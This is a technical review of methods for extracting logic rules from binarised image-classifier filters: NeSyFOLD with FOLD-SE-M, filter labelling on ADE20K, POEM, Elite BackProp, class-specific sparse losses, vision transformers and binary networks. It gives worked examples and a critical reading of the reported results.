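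| Norms | Standard deviation | Mean | On at the mean | NeSyFOLD threshold | On in NeSyFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1.41 | 4 | 5, 6 | 3.39 | 4, 5, 6 |
| 1, 1, 1, 5, 12 | 4.29 | 4 | 5, 12 | 5.40 | 12 |
| 9, 9, 10, 11, 11 | 0.89 | 10 | 11, 11 | 6.63 | all |

The formula puts the threshold below the mean whenever the standard deviation is less than four sevenths of the mean. A filter that varies little is therefore on for every picture, and its bit is useless to a rule learner even if the network's head depends on whether the activation is 9 or 11. A filter with a few very strong responses is on only for the pictures that produce them.

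### Default rules with exceptions

The bits go into a table with a row for each training picture and a column for each filter. NeSyFOLD then runs FOLD-SE-M, the version for several classes of an algorithm that Wang and Gupta (2022), in *FOLD-SE*, designed for ordinary data tables. It learns default rules, which hold unless an exception applies. The standard example is that birds fly unless they are penguins:

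$$\text{bird}\wedge\neg\,\text{ab}\rightarrow\text{flies},\qquad \text{penguin}\rightarrow\text{ab}.$$

The condition "ab", for "abnormal", is one the algorithm invents to hold the exceptions. For a given class, the algorithm works like this:

1. Start with a rule that has no conditions and so covers every picture.
2. Add the literal that best separates pictures in the class from the rest, and repeat until the rule covers at most one wrong picture for every two right ones. (The user can change this ratio.)
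3. Swap the roles of the right and wrong pictures that the rule still covers, and learn rules for the wrong ones in the same way. These are the exceptions, and they can have exceptions of their own.
4. Drop the rule if it covers too few of the right pictures. Otherwise, set aside the right pictures it covers and learn another rule for those that remain.

To choose a literal, the algorithm counts the right and wrong pictures that satisfy it ($r$ and $w$) and those that don't ($r'$ and $w'$). With $N$ pictures in all, it looks for the lowest value of

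$$\frac{\sqrt{r\,w}+\sqrt{r'\,w'}}{N}.$$

(The formula printed in the 2022 paper is different, but the scores in its worked example follow this one.)

Imagine ten bedrooms and ten bathrooms. A bed filter is on for nine bedrooms and three bathrooms, and a bathtub filter is on for those three bathrooms only. "Bed on" scores $(\sqrt{27}+\sqrt{7})/20=0.39$ and "bathtub off" scores $(\sqrt{70}+0)/20=0.42$, so the algorithm picks the bed filter. The rule now covers nine right pictures and three wrong ones, which is within the allowed ratio, so the algorithm turns to exceptions. The bathtub filter picks out the three bathrooms exactly:

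$$\text{bed}\wedge\neg\,\text{ab}_1\rightarrow\text{bedroom},\qquad \text{bathtub}\rightarrow\text{ab}_1.$$

One bedroom remains. If every rule must cover at least two pictures, the algorithm gives up on it.

*FOLD-RM* (2022), which describes an earlier algorithm in the same family, explains that a program without exceptions needs many more rules to do the same work. In Wang and Gupta's tests on 19 data tables, FOLD-SE needed 4.2 rules on average, compared with 23.6 for RIPPER, an older rule learner, and was more accurate (0.88 against 0.81). Those tasks had only two classes, and most had far fewer columns than a layer has filters. The programs are longer when FOLD-SE learns from filter bits, with about 12 rules for two kinds of scene and 52 for five.

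### Reading a labelled program

A 2023 workshop paper by Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, also called *NeSyFOLD*, prints two complete programs. The first distinguishes kitchens, bedrooms and bathrooms with 80% accuracy, using nine rules and 13 filters. Its first rule and the three exceptions to it are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{cabinet}_1\wedge\neg\,\text{ab}_1\wedge\neg\,\text{ab}_2\wedge\neg\,\text{ab}_3&\rightarrow\text{kitchen}\\
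\neg\,\text{cabinet}_4\wedge\neg\,\text{cabinet}_8&\rightarrow\text{ab}_1\\
\neg\,\text{cabinet}_2\wedge\text{bed}_1&\rightarrow\text{ab}_2\\
\neg\,\text{cabinet}_5\wedge\neg\,\text{cabinet}_6\wedge\text{countertop-toilet-sink}_1&\rightarrow\text{ab}_3
\end{aligned}
$$

These four lines contain 11 conditions. Written out without exceptions, they become 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 rules of four conditions each, for a total of 48 conditions.

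The compact form is harder to read than it looks. In Padalkar and colleagues' English translation, a picture is a kitchen if it has cabinets, no bed, and no combination of countertop, toilet and sink. This version is stricter than the rule and leaves out most of the cabinet filters. The program accepts a picture with the bed filter on as long as cabinet filter 2 is also on, and it accepts the combination of countertop, toilet and sink if cabinet filter 5 or 6 is on.

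Eight of the program's 13 filters are of this kind. The rule treats them as different conditions, since a picture with cabinet filter 1 on and filters 4 and 8 off is an exception. A reader who knows only that all three are "cabinet" filters can't tell what such a picture looks like. The workshop paper describes merging similar filters into groups before learning the rules. This cut the number of conditions from 49 to 31 for these three scenes and slightly raised accuracy, but the labelling algorithm could not yet name the groups.

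The order of the rules matters as well. FOLD-SE-M produces a decision list, in which a rule applies only if none of the rules above it does. The second program, for forest roads, desert roads and driveways, ends with these two rules for scenes:

$$\neg\,\text{house-building}_5\wedge\neg\,\text{road}_2\rightarrow\text{driveway},\qquad \neg\,\text{road}_2\rightarrow\text{forest road}.$$

The last rule can never apply, although Padalkar and colleagues discuss it as one for unusual pictures that the others miss. An earlier rule assigns every picture with the house-and-building filter on to "driveway", so that filter must be off by the time the program reaches these two rules. If the road filter is also off, the first of the two applies. If it is on, neither applies, and the program assigns the picture no class.

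The program can justify its answer for a single picture by listing the conditions that held. In the workshop paper's example, it classifies a picture as a forest road because tree filter 2 is on, there is no evidence for house filter 4, and no exception applies because tree filter 3 is on. "No evidence" is a better reading of the negated literal than "no house". The justification is much shorter than the program, so the program's length matters less to someone checking one decision. However, the justification depends entirely on the words attached to the filters.

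### Naming a filter from ten outlined pictures

The 2024 paper's labelling algorithm uses the outlined pictures in ADE20K. For each filter in the program, it does the following:

1. Find the ten pictures with the largest norms.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of its picture and use it as a mask, so that only the active region remains visible.
3. For every concept in the picture, calculate the share of the visible region that it fills.
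4. Add up each concept's shares over the ten pictures, and normalise the totals.
5. Name the filter after the concept with the highest score and every other concept whose score is within a set margin of it.

If the scores are 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for door and 0.1 for drawer, a margin of 0.1 gives the label "cabinets door". A number after each word distinguishes filters that share that word. Labels with several words suit polysemantic filters.

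Padalkar and colleagues call the score in step 3 IoU, but they divide the shared area by the area of the visible region, not by the union. The result is what La Rosa and colleagues report as activation coverage. It ignores how much of the concept lies outside the mask, which favours large objects. Take a picture of 50,000 pixels and a mask of 1,000:

| Concept | Area in the picture | Area inside the mask | NeSyFOLD's score | IoU |
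|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 20,000 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Lamp | 400 | 400 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The mask covers the whole lamp and one fortieth of the wall, yet "wall" scores higher. With this mask, a lamp of 400 pixels can't score more than 0.40, however closely the filter follows lamps. But the wall fills 40% of the picture, so a randomly placed mask of the same size would score about 0.40 for "wall" on average.

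The simpler score has an advantage. A filter that responds to headboards will always have its mask inside a bed, so "bed" is a reasonable label even though the IoU is low. Dividing the score by the concept's share of the picture would keep this advantage and correct for size. The wall would then get 0.50/0.40 = 1.25 and the lamp 0.40/0.008 = 50.

Eight filters in the kitchen program have the label "cabinet", perhaps partly because cabinets are large and fill much of a typical kitchen. The workshop paper describes its labelling procedure only briefly, as finding the concept that most often activates a filter, so it may not have used exactly the same score.

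### Does a filter keep to its label?

Padalkar and colleagues tested their labels on three sets of three scenes. For each test picture that the rules classified correctly, they found the rule that applied and the filters in it that were on. They masked the picture with each filter's feature map and judged by eye whether at least one of the label's concepts was visible. If so, they counted the filter as adhering to its label.

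Adherence rose as Padalkar and colleagues widened the margin from 0.05 to 0.20. A wider margin adds words to the label, and a masked picture has to match only one of them, so adherence can only rise or stay the same for a given set of masked pictures. Suppose a filter's masked pictures show cabinets 60% of the time, a door but no cabinets 20% of the time, and neither in the rest. For the same filter, the label "cabinets" has an adherence of 60% and "cabinets door" has 80%. They acknowledge this effect and say that the ideal is high adherence with few concepts per label, so the scores can be interpreted only alongside the length of the labels.

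The test also leaves out misclassified pictures, where a wrong label would most harm someone looking for the network's mistakes. It leaves out filters that are off, so it can't show whether "no bed" fairly describes a picture that satisfies a negated literal. A large object such as a wall or a stand of trees will also be visible through almost any mask. The researchers could have measured this effect by giving each filter another filter's label and repeating the test. If "trees" adheres almost as well to a randomly chosen filter, the score is weak evidence about the filter it came from.

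In the workshop paper they tried a more ambitious test. They trained a network on deserts, highways and lakes, extracted and labelled the rules, and then wrote a new one by hand for a class the network had never seen:

$$\text{sand}\wedge\text{water}\rightarrow\text{beach}.$$

Both filters were on for 690 of 1,000 pictures of beaches. Padalkar and colleagues take this as a sign that single filters can serve as object detectors. But they tested the rule only on beaches, so we don't know how often it also applies to other scenes. A rule that called every picture a beach would have scored 100% on this test. Lakes with sandy shores, which were among the network's training classes, would be the obvious scenes to test.

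### More classes, larger losses

For the main experiments in 2024, Padalkar and colleagues took VGG16 networks pretrained to classify ImageNet pictures and trained them further on each set of scenes or on traffic signs. The table gives averages over five runs with ordinary training. "Conditions" is the total number of conditions in the program, including those in the exceptions. The researchers also tried a training method that makes filters sparser, which gave much shorter programs.

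| Classes | Network accuracy | NeSyFOLD accuracy | NeSyFOLD fidelity | NeSyFOLD conditions | ERIC accuracy | ERIC conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 28 | 0.89 | 52 |
| 3 rooms | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 49 | 0.81 | 118 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 26 | 0.90 | 127 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 60 | 0.75 | 176 |
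| 5 rooms | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 131 | 0.63 | 171 |
| 10 rooms | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 131 | 0.36 | 208 |
| 43 traffic signs | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 418 | 0.73 | 626 |

NeSyFOLD's programs average 120 conditions, compared with 211 for ERIC's. But they use nearly as many filters (63 on average, compared with 71), so there are almost as many labels to find and check. For two rooms, NeSyFOLD uses more filters than ERIC (16 compared with 11). The condition counts also make a decision list look simpler than it is, because they leave out each rule's implicit condition that no earlier rule applied, whereas all the conditions on a path through ERIC's tree are explicit.

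The accuracy comparison is less secure. ERIC's code is proprietary, so Padalkar and colleagues copied its figures from Townsend and colleagues' papers, where the road-scene networks had started from random weights. For desert road, driveway and highway, ERIC's rules were 8.6 points less accurate than their network, and NeSyFOLD's rules were 10 points less accurate than theirs (79% against 89%). For the other set of road scenes, the two systems lost about the same amount of accuracy. NeSyFOLD's advantage in accuracy on these scenes therefore comes mainly from a better network, and there is no sign that it copies a network more faithfully than ERIC does. Even with identical networks, the comparison couldn't show which of NeSyFOLD's changes mattered, because it changed the norm, the threshold and the rule learner together.

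For rooms, the loss grows from 5 points with two classes to 10 with three, 21 with five and 28 with ten. Padalkar and colleagues attribute this to binarisation, arguing that with more classes, more filters must learn useful representations, so binarising them loses more. This is plausible, but NeSyFOLD binarises all 512 filters in the last layer regardless of the number of classes, and two other explanations also fit the figures.

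One is that the classes become harder to tell apart. With three classes, the loss is 4 points for one set of road scenes and 10 for the other. In the workshop paper, rules for the ten handwritten digits of MNIST had a fidelity of 0.91, twice that of the rules for ten rooms, so the number of classes can't be the only factor. The ten rooms include a home office, an office, a conference room and a waiting room, which share most of their furniture, and the network itself was right only 70% of the time. If two classes differ in how much of something they contain, a filter may be on for both, and only its original activation value could separate them.

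The other concerns the rules for ten rooms. The researchers learned these only from the pictures that the network was most confident about, the top tenth of each class, or roughly 400 of about 4,000 training pictures. Rules learned from clear examples can fail on ordinary ones even if the bits lose nothing important. For example, if every bathroom picture in the sample shows a sink, the learner needs no other condition, and the program misses a bathroom photographed from an angle that hides the sink. The fall from 0.70 to 0.42 therefore combines the loss from binarising with the loss from learning on an unusual sample.

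The selection still seems to have helped. With it, accuracy on the ten rooms was 0.42 ± 0.02. The workshop paper, which doesn't mention the selection, reports 0.20 ± 0.17 for the same rooms, well below ERIC's 0.36. Learning from all the pictures may produce a program that fails completely in some runs, which would suggest that the rule learner, as well as the thresholds, contributes to the low accuracy.

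A simple control would separate these causes. FOLD-SE accepts numerical columns and can choose its own cut-offs, as in "years of education at most 12" in a census example. Padalkar and colleagues could have given it the norms themselves for the same pictures and compared the two programs. Any remaining loss would not be due to NeSyFOLD's thresholds. Without that control, the best evidence of a large loss is the five-room result, where accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.64 even though the researchers report no selection.

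### POEM: checking that the named thing is there

In ERIC and NeSyFOLD, whether a filter's condition holds depends only on the filter's norm. If a filter labeled "sofa" responds strongly to a curtain, the rule's "sofa" condition will still hold. In *POEM*, Dadvar, Golab and Srivastava (2022) tried to prevent this by looking at the picture as well as the filter.

POEM first labels the filters of the last convolutional layer with the 2020 version of Network Dissection, in which a segmentation network outlines the objects. It then counts a concept as present in a picture only if three conditions hold:

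1. The segmentation network finds the concept in the picture.
2. A filter with that label is highly active, which means that at least one position exceeds the 99th percentile of the filter's activations over all the pictures.
3. At least half of the highly active area lies on the concept.

Here are four invented pictures and a filter with the label "sofa":

| Picture | Sofa in the picture? | Highly active area (pixels) | Active area on a sofa | High activation alone | POEM |
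|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa by a window | yes | 400 | 300 (75%) | sofa | sofa |
| Striped curtain, no sofa | no | 400 | 0 | sofa | – |
| Curtain, with a sofa in the corner | yes | 400 | 60 (15%) | sofa | – |
| Sofa the filter misses | yes | 0 | 0 | – | – |

The first condition removes the false positive in the second picture. The third condition removes the false positive in the third picture, which is harder to catch because that picture contains a sofa, so someone who checked only for a sofa would conclude that the filter was right.

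Finally, POEM uses decision trees and two other methods to look for rules that connect the concepts to the network's predictions. In one test, the network distinguished bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms with 92.4% accuracy. POEM found a bed in 19% of the pictures, and the network classified 99% of those as bedrooms. Since each class made up a third of the pictures, "if bed, then bedroom" covers a little over half of the bedrooms. The rules describe patterns and don't replace the network's head, so POEM has no equivalent of NeSyFOLD's accuracy or fidelity scores.

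In a longer paper, also titled *POEM*, Dadvar, Golab and Srivastava (2023) compared the system with their own version of CNN2DT, an earlier method that counts a concept as present whenever its filter is highly active. CNN2DT labels filters using Network Dissection's original collection of pictures instead of the network's own. It labeled one filter "bus" in the room network, although bedrooms and kitchens don't contain buses. In a network that told coffee shops from restaurants, it labeled a filter "toilet" that responded to coffee cups in some pictures. POEM avoids such labels because it names filters from the network's own pictures before applying the three conditions. ERIC's names also came from the network's own pictures, so this criticism doesn't apply to it. The conditions address subtler errors, such as CNN2DT tagging some pictures "sofa" when they had no sofa or when the filter was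 active away from the sofa.

Dadvar and colleagues measured how much of the important area in a picture lay on the concept. The average was 0.67 for POEM and 0.07 for CNN2DT in the room network, and 0.75 and 0.12 in the other network. POEM's averages could hardly have been low, because it accepts a concept only if the overlap is at least 0.5. POEM also scored perfectly on the relevance of its concepts, but the first condition guarantees this, because a concept counted as relevant if it appeared in at least one picture tagged with it. CNN2DT's low scores are more informative, because they suggest that a label from one set of pictures, applied wherever the filter is active in another, will often not match what the filter is responding to.

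The wrong labels did not make the rules worse at predicting the network's output. On average, decision-tree rules with CNN2DT's concepts matched the room network's prediction for 94% of the pictures they covered, compared with 91% for POEM's. But POEM's rules were shorter, averaging 1.5 concepts instead of 2.3, and covered slightly more pictures.

The 2023 version also changes the second condition. It multiplies each activation by a gradient, which measures how much the score of the predicted class would rise if the activation rose slightly, and sets negative products to zero. These products come closer than activations alone to measuring what the network relied on. A position counts only if its product is in the top 5% across all filters for that picture. For the head that computes $2a-3b$, the input (4, 2) goes to class A, and the products are 8 for the first filter and −6 for the second.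 POEM would ignore the second filter, even though it is active, because it lowers the score for class A.

The 2023 condition has a side effect, because the gradient depends on the prediction that the rules are supposed to explain. Suppose a network has one bed filter, which raises the score for bedrooms and lowers the other scores. The filter responds to a real bed in 100 pictures, and the network calls 80 of them bedrooms and 20 living rooms. With the 2022 condition, the rule "if bed, then bedroom" is right 80% of the time. With the 2023 condition, the bed no longer counts in the 20 pictures called living rooms, so the rule is right 100% of the time. The 99% figure for beds comes from the 2022 version, so it doesn't have this problem.

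Both versions also discard responses that the network uses. When the sofa filter fires on a curtain, the activation still reaches the head and can push the answer towards "living room". POEM correctly records no sofa, but its rules then omit part of the reason for the prediction. A rule that describes the picture correctly can therefore explain the network less well, particularly when the network makes a mistake. A missing concept in POEM can mean that the thing is absent, that the filter didn't fire, or that it fired on something else, so "no sofa" is even more ambiguous than a negated literal in ERIC or NeSyFOLD.

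The checks are only as reliable as the segmentation network, which also makes mistakes. Among the pictures that POEM tagged "sofa" and the CNN misclassified as living rooms, Dadvar and colleagues found beds that look like sofas. The segmentation network had apparently mistaken these beds for sofas, just as the CNN had.

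## Training networks whose filters are nearly binary

ERIC, NeSyFOLD and POEM choose thresholds after the network has been trained. Ordinary training doesn't keep a filter's values away from a threshold the network doesn't use, so many pictures may produce values just above or below it. Several groups have therefore changed the training, either to make each filter respond to fewer things or to bring its output close to one of two values before rounding.

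### One object part per filter

*Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017) presents a method for training each filter in the top layers to respond to one part of one kind of animal, such as a cat's head, without labelling any parts in the training pictures. The filters keep their real values, but the method matters for on/off analysis because it is meant to prevent a filter from responding to both heads and legs, which would give its "on" state two meanings.

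For a feature map of $n\times n$ positions, they define $n^2$ templates. Each describes a map whose activity is concentrated around one position $\mu$. The template's value at position $(i,j)$ is

$$t_{ij}=\tau\cdot\max\!\Big(1-\beta\,\frac{\lVert (i,j)-\mu\rVert_1}{n},\,-1\Big),$$

where the distance counts steps along rows and columns, $\tau$ is a small positive constant and $\beta$ is 4. On an 8 × 8 map, the value is $\tau$ at the centre, half of that one step away, zero two steps away and $-\tau$ from four steps onward. One further template has $-\tau$ everywhere and describes a silent map.

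For each picture, the network multiplies each filter's map by the template centred on the map's highest activation and sets negative products to zero. Suppose the peak is 6, a neighbour is 4 and a separate response three steps away is 5. The next layer receives $6\tau$, $2\tau$ and 0, so the separate response is lost.

Training also adds a loss for each filter, the negative mutual information between its maps $X$ and the templates $T$:

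$$\text{Loss}=-\sum_T p(T)\sum_x p(x\mid T)\log\frac{p(x\mid T)}{p(x)},\qquad p(x\mid T)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i,j}x_{ij}t_{ij}\Big).$$

The loss is low when each feature map clearly fits one template. Each filter is assigned to the class that activates it most on average. Training pushes the filter's feature maps towards a single peak for pictures of that class and towards the template with no peak for all other pictures.

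Zhang and colleagues measured how often each filter's most active region overlapped a given body part with an IoU above 0.2, and kept the filter's score for the part it overlapped most often. In VGG-16 networks that each learned to recognise one animal, the average of these scores rose from 0.50 to 0.77. But they measured the maps after multiplying them by the template, which makes any active region more compact, so some of the gain may come from the template rather than from what the filter learned.

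Accuracy fell from 98.7% to 95.4% in these single-animal networks, but rose from 89.7% to 91.6% in a VGG-16 that classified six animals. The modified networks also had an extra convolutional layer, which could account for the rise.

### A few filters per class

Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi, in *Elite BackProp*, a 2021 workshop paper, limited the number of filters that respond to each class. During training, their method adds up each filter's mean activation over the pictures of each class. The $K$ filters with the highest totals are the class's elite. For a picture of class $c$, the penalty is

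$$R=\sum_j w_{jc}\,A_j,\qquad w_{jc}=\begin{cases}0&\text{if filter } j \text{ is in the elite of } c\\ D_{jc}/D_c^{\min}&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $A_j$ is the filter's mean activation on the picture, $D_{jc}$ is its total for the class and $D_c^{\min}$ is the total of the weakest elite filter. Suppose $K=2$ and four filters have totals of 100, 80, 60 and 8 for streets. Their weights are 0, 0, 0.75 and 0.1. If their activations on a street picture are 5, 4, 3 and 1, the penalty is 0.75 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.35, nearly all of it from the filter that just missed the elite.

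Training could lower the penalty without changing any prediction, just by rescaling the filters and the next layer's weights. To prevent this, Kasioumis and colleagues recommend also penalizing the next layer's weights, although this made no significant difference in their preliminary tests.

They then extracted decision trees from the on/off values, counting a filter as on when its activation was more than one standard deviation above its mean. One network distinguished three road scenes, and another distinguished six animals. The table compares Elite BackProp with ordinary training, a penalty that makes a layer's activations sparse regardless of class, and a method that keeps only a layer's strongest activations.

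| Training | Fidelity, roads | Filters in rules | Fidelity, animals | Filters in rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.4% | 44 | 57.7% | 54 |
| General sparsity penalty | 84.4% | 19 | 59.3% | 42 |
| Strongest activations only | 86.5% | 31 | 71.2% | 48 |
| Elite BackProp | 89.9% | 12 | 72.7% | 26 |

On the road scenes, the general penalty made activations about as sparse as Elite BackProp did, but fidelity was more than five points lower. Sparsity alone therefore doesn't explain Elite BackProp's higher fidelity, and tying filters to classes seems to help. On the animals, the rules were still 71.5% accurate, compared with 89.2% for the network.

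Padalkar and colleagues got a similar result with NeSyFOLD in 2024. They trained their networks with Elite BackProp for another 50 epochs (passes through the training pictures) before extracting rules. The average number of conditions fell from 120 to 36, while the rules' average accuracy rose from 75% to 78%. Most of that gain came from the traffic signs, where accuracy rose from 75% to 85%. On the other six sets of pictures, it changed by at most three points. The rules' average accuracy remained about 12 points below the networks' average of 90%.

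### A target for every bit

*Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (Padalkar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) attributes the remaining gap to rounding. Elite BackProp reduces the number of active filters, but their outputs are still real numbers that researchers round only after training. The paper's method gives every filter a target of 0 or 1 for every training image.

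Each class gets $K$ of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer, with $K=5$ for sets of two or three scenes and $K=20$ for the ten rooms and the traffic signs. The target $t_{nj}$ for picture $n$ and filter $j$ is 1 if the filter belongs to the picture's class and 0 otherwise. The filter's soft bit is

$$s_{nj}=\sigma\big(\lVert A_{nj}\rVert_2-\theta_j\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function from the Net2Vec formula, $A_{nj}$ is the feature map and $\theta_j$ is NeSyFOLD's threshold for the filter. The sparsity loss compares soft bits with targets over $N$ pictures and $F$ filters:

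$$L_{\text{sparsity}}=-\frac{1}{NF}\sum_{n,j}\big[t_{nj}\log s_{nj}+(1-t_{nj})\log(1-s_{nj})\big].$$

The total loss is the usual classification loss (cross-entropy) plus five times this loss. For the filter with a threshold of 3.39 in the NeSyFOLD example, a norm of 6 gives a soft bit of 0.93. This adds 0.07 to the sum inside the loss if the target is 1, but 2.68 if the target is 0. After training, the researchers round the soft bits and run NeSyFOLD's rule learner on them.

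"Nearly binary" describes these soft bits, not the activations. The loss and the rule extraction use the sigmoid, but the network's head still receives ordinary feature maps. Norms of 9 and 40 both give a soft bit close to 1, although they can affect the head's output very differently. A norm can't be negative, so a soft bit can't fall below $\sigma(-\theta_j)$, which is 0.03 for a threshold of 3.39 but 0.38 for a threshold of 0.5. Padalkar and colleagues don't report how close the trained soft bits came to 0 and 1, so the evidence that the filters became nearly binary is indirect.

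They started from a VGG16 pretrained on ImageNet, trained it for 100 epochs, and compared five versions of the method. Some versions assigned each class the filters it activated most strongly, while others assigned filters at random. The table shows averages over the seven image datasets that NeSyFOLD used, with five runs on each.

| Training | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Conditions |
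|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite BackProp (baseline) | 90% | 78% | 80% | 36 |
| Strongest filters, new loss after 50 epochs | 90% | 77% | 79% | 30 |
| Strongest filters, new loss from the start | 89% | 86% | 87% | 24 |
| Random filters, new loss from the start | 90% | 87% | 87% | 17 |
| Random filters, no classification loss | 26% | 79% | 24% | 14 |
| Random filters, no thresholds | 81% | 61% | 60% | 12 |

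The thresholds are necessary. Without them, a soft bit is never below one half, so the loss can't bring an unwanted filter close to 0. Accuracy on the ten rooms without the thresholds was 8%, slightly worse than guessing.

More surprisingly, randomly chosen filters did slightly better than filters that already responded to the class. Padalkar and colleagues suggest that pretraining had not produced a good choice of filters for the new loss. They give a similar reason for the poor result when they added the loss halfway through training. But that version also trained with the new loss for only 50 epochs instead of 100, so the poor result could be due to when the filters were chosen, the shorter training, or both.

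### Checking the gain and the gap

The best version, with random filters and both losses from the start, is the source of the paper's headline figures. Average accuracy rose from 78% to 87%, so the reported 9% is a difference in percentage points. The number of conditions fell from 36 to 17, which is the reported 53%. The gap to the network is 3 points when calculated from the rounded averages and about 2.4 when calculated from the seven separate results. Those results vary a great deal:

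| Classes | Network | Rules | Difference (points) | Conditions, baseline | Conditions, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 97% | 98% | +1 | 12 | 5 |
| 3 rooms | 94% | 95% | +1 | 16 | 7 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 96% | 97% | +1 | 7 | 7 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 88% | 89% | +1 | 23 | 18 |
| 5 rooms | 85% | 75% | −10 | 30 | 8 |
| 10 rooms | 69% | 61% | −8 | 65 | 29 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 95% | −3 | 99 | 43 |

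The rules are slightly more accurate than the network with two or three classes, but still 8 to 10 points less accurate with five or ten rooms. The average gap is small because the average includes the four easy sets. For one of those easy sets, the rules did not become shorter.

The improvement over Elite BackProp is convincingly large, but its exact size is less certain. The baseline networks have the same accuracies as in the 2024 experiments, which suggests that Padalkar and colleagues reused those results. If so, the new networks also had a learning rate ten times higher than the baselines. For the ten rooms, the 2024 rules came from only the 10% of pictures the network was most confident about, while the new rules came from all of them.

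### Bits that stand for classes

The targets depend only on a picture's class. A filter assigned to kitchens has a target of 1 for every picture of a kitchen, even if no stove is visible, and a target of 0 for a picture of a stove in any other room, unless that room's class shares the filter. If training succeeded perfectly, all five kitchen filters would carry the same information, that the picture shows a kitchen. A rule such as "stove, therefore kitchen" would then be accurate even if the filter had nothing to do with stoves.

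This may also explain why the rules are shorter. The new loss may reduce the damage from rounding, as Padalkar and colleagues argue, but it also moves more of the classification into the layers below the threshold, which the rules don't explain. When the loss works well, the binary values nearly identify the class before any rules are learned. As with the original NeSyFOLD, the rules are not compared with rules learned from the norms themselves.

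Each of the 43 signs is assigned 20 of the 512 filters. This makes 860 assignments, which means many filters are assigned to more than one sign. Those filters could respond to features that their signs share, but because the assignment is random, the signs may have no visible features in common.

To see what the filters respond to, Padalkar and colleagues took the filter in the first positive condition of each class's first rule, for three rooms, and displayed the three pictures that activated it most. The filters responded to toilets and sinks in bathrooms, beds in bedrooms, and stoves and cabinets in kitchens, even in the version without the classification loss. These are sensible objects to use for recognising the rooms. But three pictures per filter can't show whether the filter is also on for a kitchen without a stove, as the training target suggests it should be.

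### A sparse layer for vision transformers

Vision transformers don't have convolutional filters in the usual sense, so Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, added units that could be binarised. A standard vision transformer combines information from all the patches of an image into one summary vector, which its head uses to classify the image. Padalkar and Gupta replaced the head with a linear layer of 128 units and applied a sigmoid to each, so every output $z$ lies between 0 and 1.

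Training combines three losses:

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{contrast}}+\beta\,\mathrm{mean}\big[-z\ln z-(1-z)\ln(1-z)\big]+\gamma\,\mathrm{mean}\,|z|.$$

The second term is the entropy of each output. It is 0.69 for an output of 0.5, 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.06 for 0.99, so minimising it pushes outputs towards 0 or 1. The third is an L1 penalty, which keeps most outputs near 0. These two terms would be lowest if every output were always 0, but the contrastive loss prevents this because it is low only when pictures of the same class have similar outputs and pictures of different classes have different ones. After training, the researchers round each output to 0 or 1 and learn rules as in NeSyFOLD.

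| Classes | Ordinary transformer | Rules | Number of rules | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 99% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 rooms | 98% | 99% | 3 | 3 |
| 5 rooms | 90% | 98% | 5 | 5 |
| 10 rooms | 76% | 94% | 10 | 14 |
| 43 traffic signs | 99% | 98% | 43 | 51 |

Over all seven sets, the rules averaged 98% accuracy and the ordinary transformer 92.9%. These results don't show that binarising improves accuracy, because the two models also have different training losses and Padalkar and Gupta didn't put an ordinary classifier on top of the same 128 units. The contrastive loss could be responsible for the whole gain. The 18-point improvement on the ten rooms, from the same pretrained transformer, is also large enough that another group should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it.

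The number of rules equals the number of classes in all five rows. Here too the bits seem to be close to a code for the class. For three rooms, the labelled program is an ordered list:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{bed}&\rightarrow\text{bedroom}\\
\neg\,\text{water cooler-tray-refrigerator-range}&\rightarrow\text{bathroom}\\
\text{refrigerator}_2&\rightarrow\text{kitchen}
\end{aligned}
$$

The program is very short, easy to read and 99% accurate, but the names of two of its three conditions are unreliable. When the researchers looked at the pictures that activated the three units most, only the first unit had a clear meaning. The other two responded to a mixture of things, and Padalkar and Gupta acknowledge that some of their labels can mislead.

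### Networks that are binary by construction

Researchers can build a network in which every weight and hidden activation is either +1 or −1, instead of encouraging filters to be nearly binary. In such a network, a 3 × 3 filter over one channel of these values might be on when its weighted sum is positive. Each of the nine products is +1 if the input matches the weight and −1 if it doesn't, so the filter is on exactly when at least five of the nine inputs match. This rule gives the filter's output exactly at every position of the picture. Burkhardt and colleagues extracted convolutional rules from binary networks in 2021.

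An exact rule can still be too long to read. Written with only "and" and "or", a rule that requires at least five of nine conditions to hold needs 126 conjunctions, one for each way of choosing five conditions from the nine. A filter that reads 128 channels has 1,152 inputs, so its rule would be too long to write out in this form.

Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, trained binary networks on small images and studied a later part of the network, the 256 dense units of the last hidden layer, rather than filters. For each unit, they trained a Tsetlin machine to predict from the pixels whether the unit is on. A Tsetlin machine's model consists of conjunctions that count for or against an answer, so the results are logical conditions on the brightness of specific pixels.

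They then gave the trained head three versions of the 256 values: the real values before the last rounding, their signs alone, and the bits that the Tsetlin machines predicted. The last column shows how many of the predicted bits were right on average.

| Pictures | Real values | Signs only | Predicted bits | Bits predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.98% | 98.98% | 84.68% | 84.3% |
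| Clothing | 87.83% | 87.83% | 78.41% | 85.1% |
| Japanese characters | 96.93% | 96.93% | 58.80% | 73.7% |

Taking only the signs could not have caused any loss here, because this network's head begins by taking the sign of its input. The head therefore computes with identical numbers in the first two columns. We can't infer from this result how taking only the signs would affect an ordinary head, such as the one that computes $2a-3b$ from real values.

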